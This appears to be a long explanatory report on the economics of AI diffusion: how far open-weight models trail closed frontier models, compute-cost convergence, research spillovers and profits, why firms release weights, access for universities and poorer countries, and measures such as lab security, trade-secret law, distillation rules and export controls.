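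Raschka used another Artificial Analysis index and measured an open-weight model's lag as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first reached its score. The best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, while Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368. Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it grew by a day every day because nobody released a better open-weight model. Lags counted on release day therefore make followers look closer than they usually are. Release-day lags also show no steady trend. They were 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 in 2025 and 95 for Kimi K3 in 2026. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind on 3 December.

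The lag seems to be longer for hacking. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models on 70 short security tasks and on simulated company networks. On the short tasks, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 matched closed models four months older, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* On a 32-step attack that would take an expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a closed model nearly seven months older. AISI had measured lags of six to ten months through most of 2025. The US government's testing centre, CAISI, also judged GLM-5.2 significantly worse at hacking than the strongest closed American models. Its successor, GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind in October, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

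| Measure | Date | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, many benchmarks, lenient test | January–May 2026 | 4 months |
| Epoch AI, many benchmarks, strict test | January–May 2026 | 6 months |
| AISI, hacking | July 2026 | 4–7 months |
| Mozilla, task length | September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI, hacking | October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| Raschka, Artificial Analysis index | 3 December 2026 | 93 days |

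### Why the true lag may be longer

Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that each benchmark suits a particular period, because it no longer separates good models from better ones once most score near the maximum. So they divided the history of language models into three periods (early scaling, reasoning and agents) and chose separate benchmarks for each. The time open-weight models took to match a period's first closed model roughly halved from one period to the next. In the latest period, Kimi K2.6 overtook Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months.

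But followers can match a model such as Opus 4.5 sooner without getting any closer to the newest one, because OpenAI and Anthropic keep releasing new models. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 three days after Kimi K2.6 came out, and the average interval between OpenAI's and Anthropic's releases has fallen from 213 days in the first period to 51 in the third.

Developers can also tune their models to public benchmarks by training them on very similar tasks. Kimi K3 scored higher than Claude Fable 5 on the tests Cloutier and colleagues selected, yet they prefer Fable 5 for their daily work. Epoch AI notes that its estimate of the gap may be too low because open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, which developers can't tune for.

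The lag also differs widely between tasks, which a single figure doesn't show. Mozilla reports that Kimi K3 scored 88.3 on a test of command-line work, compared with 88.8 for the best closed model. On professional knowledge work, it was 92 points behind Fable 5 on Elo, a rating scale borrowed from chess. A 92-point lead means winning about 63% of direct comparisons.

All these measures count from a model's release. Cloutier and colleagues calculate that if the model behind Fable 5 finished training in mid-February, Anthropic had it for 114 days before releasing it. Adding that to a public lag of three to six months means that an equally good model can be downloaded seven to ten months after the leader first has its own. The gap between the companies' internal models may be smaller, since followers also need time to test and release theirs. OpenAI had earlier held GPT-4 for 218 days before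 release, so longer safety testing doesn't explain why followers now match a given model faster.

### Cheaper training helps both sides

Training a model to a given level of performance gets cheaper every year. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two results of this trend. More developers can afford any given level of performance, which the paper calls the access effect. Each developer can also get better performance for the same money, which it calls the performance effect. Because the performance effect also applies to the biggest spenders, they are usually the first to reach new abilities.

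In symbols, performance is

p = f_a(f_h(i))

where i is the money spent, f_h converts money into compute, and f_a converts compute into performance. Better chips improve f_h and better methods improve f_a.

The table compares a developer who spends $10 million on training a model with one who spends $1 billion. Pilz and colleagues cite estimates that the compute a dollar buys doubles every two years, and that better methods halved the compute needed for image recognition every nine months. Together, these gains mean a dollar buys about 3.6 times as much effective compute a year later. The table measures effective compute in units of what $10 million bought at the start.

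| Year | $10 million budget | $1 billion budget |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100 |
| 1 | 3.6 | 360 |
| 2 | 13 | 1,300 |
| 3 | 45 | 4,500 |
| 3.6 | 100 | 10,000 |

After 3.6 years, the smaller developer can train the model that only the larger one could afford at the start. By then, the larger developer still has 100 times as much effective compute as the smaller one. If efficiency improved fivefold each year, the wait would fall to 2.9 years, but the ratio would still be 100.

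Smaller developers can catch up on tasks where performance has a ceiling. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a bigger budget hardly helps there. It can help much more in trading or lawsuits, where the side with a slightly better model may take the entire gain.

The model assumes that budgets stay constant, that everyone benefits equally from better chips and methods, and that developers use only the models they train themselves. In practice, the leaders have increased their spending faster than others and keep some methods and chips to themselves, which widens the gap. But followers can download open weights, buy access or learn from a competitor's answers, which is one reason actual lags are months rather than years. Another is that companies such as Moonshot have far more than a hundredth of the leaders' money.

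### Whether small budgets converge on large ones

A hundredfold difference in compute matters less if each extra unit of compute adds less. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that diminishing returns will make models converge, even if a few companies increase their spending exponentially. They start from the scaling law for prediction error, in which the gap between two developers is

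gap = k·C_small^(−α) − k·C_large^(−α)

As both developers' effective compute grows, both terms approach zero, and so does the gap.

The next table applies this to the same two budgets, again with α at 0.1. It shows error above the scaling law's floor, with the smaller developer's error starting at 1. In one version the leader's budget stays at $1 billion, and in the other it grows 3.5-fold a year, as the cost of frontier training has.

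| Year | $10 million | $1 billion, fixed | Gap | $1 billion, growing | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.37 | 0.63 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 0.78 | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.39 |
| 5 | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.35 |
| 10 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.23 |

With a growing budget, the gap widens for about two years and then slowly closes. The table's later rows are unrealistic, because ten years of that growth would take the leader's budget to $276 trillion, far more than the world economy produces in a year. The leaders' spending will have to slow well before then, which would make the gap smaller than the table shows.

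A smaller gap in prediction error may still be a large gap in usefulness. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), co-written by all three of the earlier paper's authors, shows that whether the gap closes depends on the measure. On any measure with an upper limit, such as the percentage of correct answers, the gap eventually disappears because both developers approach the same limit. On a measure without a limit, it disappears only if performance grows more slowly than log(log C), which itself rises by only about 0.7 as C goes from 10²⁴ to 10⁴⁸ FLOP.

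Task length has no upper limit. Suppose a task consists of independent steps and a model fails each step with probability ε. The longest task it finishes half the time then has about 0.69/ε steps. Here are two models with invented error rates, early on and some years later:

| | Error per step | Success on a ten-step task | Task length at 50% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follower, early | 2% | 82% | 34 steps |
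| Leader, early | 1% | 90% | 69 steps |
| Follower, later | 0.2% | 98% | 346 steps |
| Leader, later | 0.05% | 99.5% | 1,386 steps |

The gap between the two models on ten-step tasks shrinks from nearly nine percentage points to 1.5, but their gap in task length grows from 35 steps to 1,040. In an example from Fogelson and colleagues, an engineer who checks an AI agent's code every few hours will eventually see little difference. An engineer who wants to hand over the longest possible job will see the difference grow.

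Like task length, Epoch AI's index has no ceiling and rises roughly with the logarithm of compute. If leaders and followers increase their effective compute at the same rate, an 8-point gap between them stays the same, so diminishing returns alone won't close it.

The convergence argument, like Pilz and colleagues' basic model, assumes that better chips and methods reach everyone. Fogelson and colleagues accept that secrecy could slow followers considerably, but point out that followers would still converge with leaders on measures with a limit, as long as some progress is shared. That is true in the long run, which could mean decades. They also show that gaps normally widen before they close, so leaders could pull ahead for years without contradicting the theory.

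### Making up for a tenth of the compute

Epoch AI has considered the same question over a shorter period. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Epoch AI examined three ways a follower could close such a gap: inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods, and distillation.

Small laboratories have some advantage in inventing methods, because they need to save compute and lose less when a risky idea fails than they would in a huge training run. But the leaders can run more experiments, and the Transformer, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from Google or OpenAI. Epoch AI also doubts that copying or distillation is worth a factor of ten. It concludes that followers probably can't fully make up for their disadvantage, although a breakthrough might change that.

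This fits the measured lags reasonably well. If effective compute at the frontier grows 10- to 15-fold a year, a developer with a tenth of the compute and equally good methods would be ten to 12 months behind. A lag of four to seven months corresponds to having a fifth to a half of the leaders' effective compute. Followers therefore seem to narrow the compute gap by a factor of two to five, similar to the several-fold saving Epoch AI expects from distillation. The calculation is rough, because the tenfold compute gap is based on only a few companies and nobody knows the frontier's growth rate exactly.

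In Epoch AI's data, DeepSeek-R1 scored 139.7 in January 2025 after about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training, and Kimi K2.5 scored 148.2 a year later after about 5.8 × 10²⁴. The followers thus gained 8.5 points with little extra training compute. The best score among closed models rose by 12.4 points over roughly the same period, so the gap widened from 3 points to 7. Better methods and data, including any distillation, gave the followers a gain about two-thirds as large as the leaders'. By July 2026, Kimi K3 had cut the gap to 5 points, but Epoch AI's data include no training compute figure for it, so outsiders can't tell how much of that came from more compute.

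Epoch AI expects the gap between Chinese and American companies to narrow little in the next two or three years, because export controls and limited domestic chip production hold Chinese companies back. After that, China may be able to make, rent or smuggle enough chips to catch up. Tang Jie, Zhipu's chief executive, has said the gap may be widening.

Some followers may be content to stay a few months behind and compete on price. AISI calculated that security tasks both models solved every time cost an average of $12.50 each with Claude Opus 4.5 and $0.28 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

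## Who pays for ideas that others can copy, and who can use them?

Developers that learn from frontier research and sell similar abilities for a fraction of the price are good for customers, but they could make that research unprofitable. Companies and their investors pay for nearly all frontier research, so its future depends partly on how much of the benefit they can keep. Universities and poorer countries get many of the ideas free but lack the chips to use them.

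### What innovators usually keep

The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators had kept only about 2.2% of the gains from their innovations since 1948. Customers got most of the rest, largely through lower prices. In his estimate, an innovator starts with about 7% of the gain, and this share shrinks by about a fifth each year as competitors catch up. If the gain itself lasts forever, and future money is discounted at 9% a year (a rate chosen here because it reproduces his result), the innovator's share of the total is

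0.07 × 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.20) ≈ 0.022

A company can profit from research even if it keeps only a small share of the benefits. If $10 billion of research produces $1 trillion of benefits, a 2.2% share is $22 billion. But with the same share, the company would lose money on research whose benefits are worth ten times its cost. Arrow expected markets to neglect this kind of project.

A company's research affects other companies in two opposite ways, by giving them ideas and by taking their customers. Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013), in *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry*, separated the two effects by measuring how close firms were in technology and how close they were in the markets where they sold. One measure of technological closeness between firms i and j is

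TECH_ij = Σ T_iτ·T_jτ / √(Σ T_iτ² · Σ T_jτ²)

where T_iτ is the share of firm i's patents in technology class τ. Suppose one firm has half its patents in chip design and half in software, and another has half in software and half in medical imaging. Their closeness is 0.25 / 0.5 = 0.5. The same calculation with shares of sales gives their closeness as competitors. Research by a firm that is close in technology but sells something else should help, while research by a direct competitor in an unrelated technology should hurt.

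An industry boom could raise every firm's research and productivity at the same time, which would look like a spillover. To rule this out, Bloom and his co-authors used changes in tax credits, which altered the cost of research for some firms and not others. They found that the benefits of shared ideas outweighed the lost business and the return to society was at least twice the return to the firm.

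*Have R&D Spillovers Declined in the 21st Century?* (Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen, 2019) extended the data to 2015 and the sample to 1,985 American firms. It estimates the return on additional research at 58% for society and 14% for the firm doing it. Innovation Growth Lab's evidence review, *Measuring the Social Returns of R&D Investment* (2026), gives a range of £5 to £20 in social value for each £1 spent on research.

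These studies give good reason to expect large spillovers from AI research, but they don't measure those spillovers. They sample listed companies that file patents, and AI companies keep many of their most valuable methods out of patents.

### Why AI companies spend so much anyway

OpenAI spent more on research and development in 2025 than it earned in revenue. This is surprising if innovators keep little of the value of their ideas, because AI research should then be short of private money.

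A head start partly explains why developers pay for ideas that others can copy. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*. Open-weight models are usually three to seven months behind, so a new model earns much of its money before anyone can download an equivalent.

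A company's profit depends heavily on how long its lead lasts. Suppose a company spends $20 billion a year on research and releases a new model every six months. Before research costs, it earns $2 billion a month until a competitor matches its latest model, then nothing until its next release. If competitors take six months to catch up, the company earns $24 billion a year and makes a $4 billion profit after research costs. If they take three months, it earns $12 billion and loses $8 billion. It could respond by releasing models more often, as OpenAI and Anthropic have done.

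Companies also profit from ideas by owning things that are harder to copy, mainly chips and customer relationships. A competitor that learns Anthropic's methods still needs the capacity to serve Anthropic's customers. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic earned $1.70 for every dollar it spent on compute, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO*.

Rivalry may even push spending too high. Imagine that an extra $5 billion lets a company release a model three months early and take $8 billion of profit from its competitors, while customers gain $2 billion from having the model sooner. The company comes out $3 billion ahead. Society as a whole comes out $3 billion behind, because the $8 billion only changed hands:

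8 − 8 + 2 − 5 = −3

The early release would be worthwhile for society only if competitors learned at least $3 billion worth of new ideas from it.

Anthropic's prospectus shows how strong the competitive pressure is. According to Zvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the company's core plan is to have AI improve its successors, and it expects to lose to its competitors if this fails. Lucking and colleagues found that across American industry, the benefits of one company's research to others outweighed the business its rivals lost. Nobody has tested this for frontier AI, where a few companies sell similar products to the same customers. The field could easily be spending too much on racing to the same milestone and too little on research that competitors would copy at once.

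### Have cheap copies hurt the leaders?

The research company Morningstar estimates that the price of processing a fixed amount of text at a fixed level of performance fell from $17 at the end of 2024 to 50 cents in autumn 2026, according to TechCentral.ie. Competition caused only part of this drop, since better chips and methods also made each answer cheaper to produce. The estimate also tracks a level of performance that was new in 2024, whereas the leading AI companies earn most of their money from newer models.

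New models can cost far more to use than DeepSeek's best model. In July, Hindustan Times reported that the average task in one set of tests cost $0.04 with DeepSeek's model, $0.95 with Kimi K3 and $2.75 with Claude Fable. Customers have responded by moving a lot of work to open-weight models. On Vercel, a platform for software developers, these models' share of the text processed rose from 13% in April to more than half in August.

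But Anthropic still took nearly two-thirds of the spending on Vercel. Even if it had processed every token that open-weight models didn't, it would have earned nearly twice as much per token as they did. The same pattern appears in the companies' revenues. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $30 billion at the start of the year and $105 billion in August. China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much as the two together, according to Epoch AI.

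Anthropic's growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to about 47% in the third, according to *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026), a Russian news report. OpenAI, rather than a Chinese laboratory, seems to have taken the most business from it. Among some 120,000 companies that use both firms' tools through the marketplace OpenRouter, Anthropic's share of their combined spending fell from three-quarters in January to about half in September, according to Hindustan Times' *The AI Price War Is Heating Up*. The same article reports that businesses had turned to cheap Chinese models for some tasks.

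The leaders' finances are too different for a single verdict:

| Third quarter of 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $17.0 billion | $10.0 billion |
| Operating loss | $0.6 billion, including staff shares | $10.9 billion, excluding staff shares |
| Adjusted operating margin | 15% | −109% |

Two accounting differences affect the comparison. OpenAI's loss would be about $13.5 billion if it included the shares it gave to staff. Anthropic counts the full price of Claude sold through cloud companies as revenue, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some similar sales.

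Investors have noticed the difference between OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI hoped to raise another $30 billion in the autumn and got less than half of that, according to CzechCrunch's *OpenAI se topí ve ztrátách, Anthropic mu byznysově utíká*. Anthropic went public in November and was worth $1.8 trillion after its first day of trading, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Is Public*. In August, Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concluded from Anthropic's case that money was unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute. That still looks right for Anthropic but less certain for OpenAI.

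Some followers are losing money too. In 2025, MiniMax and Zhipu spent two to three times what they earned and had no plans to become profitable soon, according to Epoch AI's *In both China and the US, compute makes up more than 50%*. In August 2026, DeepSeek raised its price for generated text by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6, which Mozilla calls the first list-price rise for an open model. So copying has made older abilities very cheap, but it hasn't yet stopped investors from paying for new ones. That could change quickly if followers caught up much faster, because the leaders' chip contracts require them to pay even if customers leave.

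### Why companies give models away

Several Chinese developers and Meta spend large sums on models and then publish the weights. A company can gain from this in several ways.

Openness helps companies recruit, because many researchers want outsiders to see and use their work. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that publishing was more a matter of culture than business, and that it made the company attractive to talent. A popular free model can also become a standard. If thousands of programmers build tools around it, its developer can use their improvements and doesn't have to adapt to a standard that a competitor controls.

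A third motive is to sell something that people use together with the model. Suppose a customer will pay $100 for an AI service that requires both a model and chip time from a cloud company. If the model's owner charges $60, the cloud company can charge at most $40. If the model is free, the cloud company can charge up to $100. The investor Gavin Baker similarly argued in Big Technology's *AI Model Prices Are Falling At The Worst Moment* that two or three dominant laboratories with 90% margins would be bad for sellers of power, chips, cloud services and software.

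Free model weights can also weaken a competitor by limiting what it can charge. A company that makes its money elsewhere loses little by publishing them.

Companies' positions on regulation fit these interests fairly well. In July 2026, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and Google signed a letter urging Washington not to restrict open weights. Anthropic, which depends on selling access to closed models, did not sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). OpenAI's position is less clear. It signed the letter, but days earlier Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) had reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models.

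A commercial interest doesn't make an argument wrong, though. Anthropic says it has never sought a ban, and that a capable open model might help someone make a pandemic virus far faster than others could develop defences.

Meta has acted on most of these motives at one time or another. It earns its money from advertising, and in 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that releasing Llama cost the company little because selling access to models wasn't its business. After Llama 4 was poorly received in 2025, Meta hired an expensive new team and went back to closed models. In August 2026 it released Muse Glimmer, an open-weight model small enough to run on a laptop, and promised to release the weights of its most advanced model, Muse Spark 1.2, according to Business Standard's *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push*.

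In an essay, Zuckerberg presented Meta's return to open weights as a way to keep a few companies from controlling AI. Mint's *Meta open sources Muse Glimmer AI model* reports that in the same essay he asked for looser American rules on training data and defended distillation, but supported export controls on chips. All of this would help a company that has plenty of chips but not the best model. Meta's openness therefore seems to depend on its competitive position, and it could end again if Meta took the lead.

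Chinese developers earn more from cloud services, project contracts and compute usage than from subscriptions, according to Bamboo Works' *Where China's AI models really make money*. Alibaba owns a large cloud business, so a free model advertises its servers. DeepSeek, by contrast, has to compete with anyone who downloads its weights and sells access to the model. In July it charged $0.28 per million tokens for one of its models, while the cheapest outside provider charged $0.18. Developers without a cloud business therefore have the weakest commercial reason to keep releasing their weights.

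But open weights win them customers who might not trust a distant supplier. When US government restrictions made Claude Fable unavailable for three weeks in 2026, many companies began testing models they could get from several providers or run on their own machines.

### What it takes to use a free idea

Reading about a method requires no special chips, running a model requires some, adapting it requires more, and training one requires the most. The table again uses a chip speed of 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second and a price of $2 an hour.

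| Use | Example | Chips or compute | Cost of chip time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a method | DeepSeek's paper on GRPO | None | None |
| Run a small model | Muse Glimmer, 30 billion parameters | A good laptop | None beyond the laptop |
| Run a very large model | Kimi K3, 2.8 trillion parameters | 24 H100s | $48 an hour |
| Adapt a model | Fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter Qwen on R1's answers | 2 × 10²¹ FLOP | About $2,800 |
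| Train a mid-sized model | 70 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | About $9 million |
| Train a frontier model | The earlier worked example | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | About $694 million |

Kimi K3 needs many chips because its weights take up 1.4 terabytes when stored at 4 bits per parameter. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone fill 18 chips. A server usually holds eight, so running the model takes three servers. Those servers can handle many people at once, so most users are better off paying a cloud provider by the token than running the model themselves.

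Smaller models are less capable but still useful. Mozilla reports that in September the best open model was three points behind the closed leader on the Artificial Analysis index. The best model that fits on one server was ten points behind, and the best for a single chip was 23 behind. Some valuable uses need even less. A broadcaster in New Zealand has built speech models for the Māori language, and farmers in East Africa can diagnose diseased cassava leaves with a model that runs on a phone without a signal.

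Access to chips is one of several obstacles to using open models. In a 2026 survey of about 1,400 developers, Mozilla found that 27% named high computing costs as a challenge, and nearly as many named security, maintenance and the difficulty of running the software. The share naming cost hardly varied between most regions, but the share naming a lack of specialised support ranged from 17% in Western Europe and Israel to 31% in South Asia. The survey probably understates the problem of cost in poor countries, because people who can't afford to use these models are unlikely to answer questions about them.

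### Universities and poorer countries

Academic researchers can do much of the work in the table, but not the most expensive part. In 2024, Apoorv Khandelwal and colleagues at Brown University surveyed 50 researchers at 35 institutions, who typically had one to eight chips for a few days or weeks at a time. Eight H100s running for a month deliver about 8 × 10²¹ FLOP, enough to repeat the Qwen fine-tuning four times. Training the 70-billion-parameter model on those chips would take more than 60 years. The survey was small and is now two years old, but no plausible improvement since then would let a department train a frontier model.

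Konwinski, in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, complains that universities produced many of the breakthroughs behind modern AI and now can't access the systems built on them. The essay offers no data and overstates the case, since academics can buy access to most leading models and download others. But they can't inspect the closed models' weights or test a new method at the scale companies use.

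The differences between countries are larger. Researchers at the University of Oxford found in 2025 that only about 32 countries had data centres specialised for AI. A company elsewhere can rent chips abroad, but it pays world prices. The $2,800 fine-tuning run is a trivial expense for a business in California, but it exceeds Kenya's annual economic output per person.

Knowledge may be spreading faster than chips. *AI Diffusion to Low-Middle Income Countries* (Andersson Lipcsey, 2024) compared 16 lower-middle-income countries with Sweden, Britain, France and Hungary on trade, joint research and the transfer of knowledge between firms, and found a large but narrowing gap. It left out the poorest countries for lack of data and did not measure access to compute, so the narrowing gap is weak evidence of who could train a model.

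### What public money can buy

Governments and researchers have proposed remedies whose costs differ by a factor of thousands. Some countries buy chips for their researchers to share. Britain's largest shared machine is Isambard-AI in Bristol. Switzerland has also used its public supercomputers to train Apertus, a model that two universities and the national computing centre released in 2025 with its weights, data and training code. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, has proposed an international laboratory modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory. Konwinski wants a "research commons" that would give scientists from many institutions chips, models and engineers.

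China's government describes AI as an international public good and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in 2025. Chinese companies have already released open-weight models that other countries can use.

| Remedy | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Isambard-AI | £225 million | About 5,400 chips for British researchers |
| Apertus | About $9 million of chip time, plus staff, experiments and the machine itself | A fully open model with 70 billion parameters, trained on more than 1,000 languages |
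| International laboratory | €30–35 billion over three years | A proposal |
| Research commons | No figure | A proposal |
| Chinese open weights | Free to download | Models a few months behind the frontier, for anyone with chips to run them |

Apertus is the best value for anyone who wants a model that can be studied from its training data up. On general language tests it came close to Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, which was more than a year older, so it is a poor choice for someone who wants the most capable free model. Chinese open-weight models are much stronger, but they usually come without the training data, and the supply could stop. Hindustan Times reported in July that Beijing was considering limits on downloads from abroad. China's draft export controls of October would exempt technology that is already public, but that doesn't guarantee that the next model will be released. Even with open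 models, countries without chips would have to rent them.

The main objection to all these remedies is that they would fund something other than frontier training. Isambard-AI could train a model like Apertus in about a month, but the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP run would take the whole machine more than seven years. Even the international laboratory would spend about €11 billion a year, not much more than Anthropic spent on compute in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Konwinski concedes that a commons could not match the largest companies' budgets, but hopes that scarcity will lead its researchers to ideas those companies overlook.

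Barnett's estimates give that hope some support, since they suggest that many important training improvements need far less compute than Isambard-AI has. Shared compute is therefore a reasonable way to fund the research that Arrow expected companies to neglect, as well as independent checks of their claims. It won't give a government its own frontier model. Since the results would be public, the companies with the most chips could also use them, and might gain the most.

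## Can the spread of AI knowledge be slowed, and what can be done once it has spread?

Companies can protect their methods with tighter security, lawsuits and restrictions on customers, and governments can add export controls. Each measure delays some people, but none does much to contain a method that is already public or that a competitor discovers independently. Because these measures mostly delay the spread of knowledge, their value depends partly on how people use the extra time.

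### Security inside companies

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a well-known case for secrecy in "Lock Down the Labs", a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024). He estimated that keeping their methods secret could give American laboratories an advantage worth 10 to 100 times as much compute. Export controls, by comparison, made compute perhaps three times as expensive for Chinese laboratories. Yet thousands of people had access to the most important secrets, companies barely vetted them, and researchers talked at parties. Aschenbrenner thought that only dozens of people at a company needed the key details of any one method, so the company could vet and monitor them. He pointed out that trading firms keep secrets that an employee could give away in an hour.

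The size of the advantage depends on how long the secrets last. Aschenbrenner assumed that better methods make compute about three times as effective each year. If a company kept every improvement to itself for t years, its advantage would be

advantage = 10^(0.5·t)

That is tenfold after two years and a hundredfold after four, but only 1.8-fold after six months. (He expected some further gains on top of this trend.)

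Two years now looks optimistic. Aschenbrenner named reinforcement learning as one of the coming breakthroughs that American companies should protect, but the Chinese company DeepSeek had already published its reinforcement learning algorithm, GRPO, four months before his essay appeared.

He accepted that security might slow research by 10%, arguing that 90% of full speed with a lead is better than full speed with everything stolen. That comparison assumes that without tighter security, everything leaks at once. A company working 10% slower loses 1.2 months of progress a year. Over three years, this would shrink its lead over a competitor that makes its own discoveries by 3.6 months, and open-weight models are usually only three to seven months behind.

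*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, describes what such security would involve. A company can keep a model's weights on a few servers, but its methods are spread across code, documents, messages and people's heads. A few lines of code, a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen can be enough to reveal one. Even the most valuable methods can be easy to steal, since the idea behind the Transformer could be explained in a phone call. The report lists 44 ways to obtain a secret, from hacking outdated software to bribery, and proposes five levels of security, each adding to the one before.

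| Level | Attacker it should stop | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One amateur with a few days and $1,000 | Monitoring of important computers |
| 2 | One professional with a few weeks and $10,000 | Sharing sensitive research only with teams that need it |
| 3 | Ten professionals with several months and $1 million, or an insider | Formal compartments, no personal devices, monitoring of staff behaviour |
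| 4 | 100 specialists with a year, $10 million and a state behind them | Isolated networks, shielded rooms, travel rules, reviews of publications |
| 5 | 1,000 specialists with several years and $1 billion | No remote work, separate sites and suppliers, housing on site |

The report illustrates how compartments work with a hypothetical Dr Chen, who prepares training data and needs to know how a secret training recipe responds to it. At level 3, she gets a summary without the sensitive details, and the system logs the transfer. At level 4, two people must approve the summary, and her copy carries a unique mark that would identify it if it leaked. At level 5, she doesn't know who works on the recipe. Two researchers write the summary, a security officer reviews it, and she receives it on a removable drive.

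Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think many companies already meet the first two levels, which cost little. The third resembles what defence contractors do. The top two would change how a company works and might require government help and years of preparation. These judgements come from 20 experts rather than from tests, and only one is listed as a specialist in AI research. The report is therefore a better guide to how attackers work than to how much its measures would slow research. Most experts from the intelligence world considered physical protections such as shielded rooms essential, while some cybersecurity specialists doubted that they were worth the money.

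Even level 5 can't hide what a product does. The report gives reasoning models as an example of an idea that outsiders can easily notice and work out for themselves.

### Trade secrets and people who leave

A trade secret is information that is valuable because others don't know it. Bloomberg Government's *AI Will Force Trade Secret Calculus Shift, Escalate Tactics* (2026) explains that owners lose protection if they don't take reasonable steps to keep the information secret, and that to win a case they must prove that someone obtained it by improper means. It is legal to take a product apart to see how it works, or to come up with the same idea independently. The law can therefore help owners against theft, but it doesn't stop competitors from discovering the same information through their own research.

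Legal action works better against the copying of files than against the spread of know-how. In early 2024, US authorities announced the arrest of a man accused of taking AI code from Google in 2022 and 2023. Copying a file leaves evidence, although others may have used the file by the time anyone is arrested. It is much harder to prove that a researcher who changed jobs is using a former employer's secret and not just general experience. xAI has sued OpenAI, accusing it of poaching staff.

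*Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context* (Tishler, 2026) describes a borderline case in which an engineer leaves a laboratory knowing which questions best draw out its model's abilities, and uses them to help a new employer distil that model. Tishler, a trade secrets lawyer, thinks the list of questions could itself be a trade secret, even if anyone may ask each question.

Companies could slow the spread of know-how more by stopping staff from joining competitors, but California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, refuses to enforce nearly all such agreements. These limits would also have a serious drawback. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, now one of OpenAI's main competitors, partly because they thought OpenAI took too little account of risk. A strict ban would have protected OpenAI's methods, but it would also have stopped these employees from founding Anthropic.

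### Controls on distillation

A customer who trains a competing model on OpenAI's or Anthropic's answers without permission breaks the company's terms, but Tishler considers it an open question whether this is also trade secret theft. The closest precedent she cites is *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), in which a program collected more than 43 million insurance quotes from a public website in four days. The appeals court held that taking so much by machine could be improper even though anyone could look up a single quote. But in 2024 the same court said that automated collection may be legitimate in some cases, according to Bloomberg Government.

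Distillation is also hard to prove. A developer accused of it can reply that it used the other model's answers only to check its own model, which also takes large numbers of questions. Few developers are likely to admit to distillation, but in court in 2026 Musk said that xAI had "partly" distilled OpenAI's models and that using other AIs to validate one's own was standard practice.

The US government has threatened penalties beyond contracts. In July 2026, after Moonshot released Kimi K3, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions and the Entity List, which restricts American exports to listed companies, would be "on the table" for covert distillation on an industrial scale. At meetings in Chengdu that month, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique, The Straits Times reported. They said they were open to acting against real theft of intellectual property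 but made no concrete commitments. Chinese developers have since asked their own regulator how to distinguish ordinary use of foreign models from organised collection.

China's reply is accurate about distillation, which American companies use too, but it doesn't address the complaint about fake accounts. Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, argues that a ban on distillation would be unenforceable, because any customer can turn a model's answers into training data, and that Washington should punish the fraud instead. He expects this to slow Chinese progress but not stop it.

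Blocking a developer's accounts can stop it from collecting new answers until it opens other accounts, and sanctions could hurt a company that needs American suppliers or customers. Neither measure can recall stored answers or published weights. These measures may also hurt others. Tishler asks what happens to a start-up that builds its product on an open-weight model and later learns that the model's developer distilled it illegally, which is unclear under current law.

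### Export controls on models and methods

A government can cut off access to a closed model quickly because the model runs on its developer's servers. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which were unavailable for 19 days, until 1 July. The order did not affect Anthropic's methods or other developers' models, and it gave customers a reason to look for alternatives.

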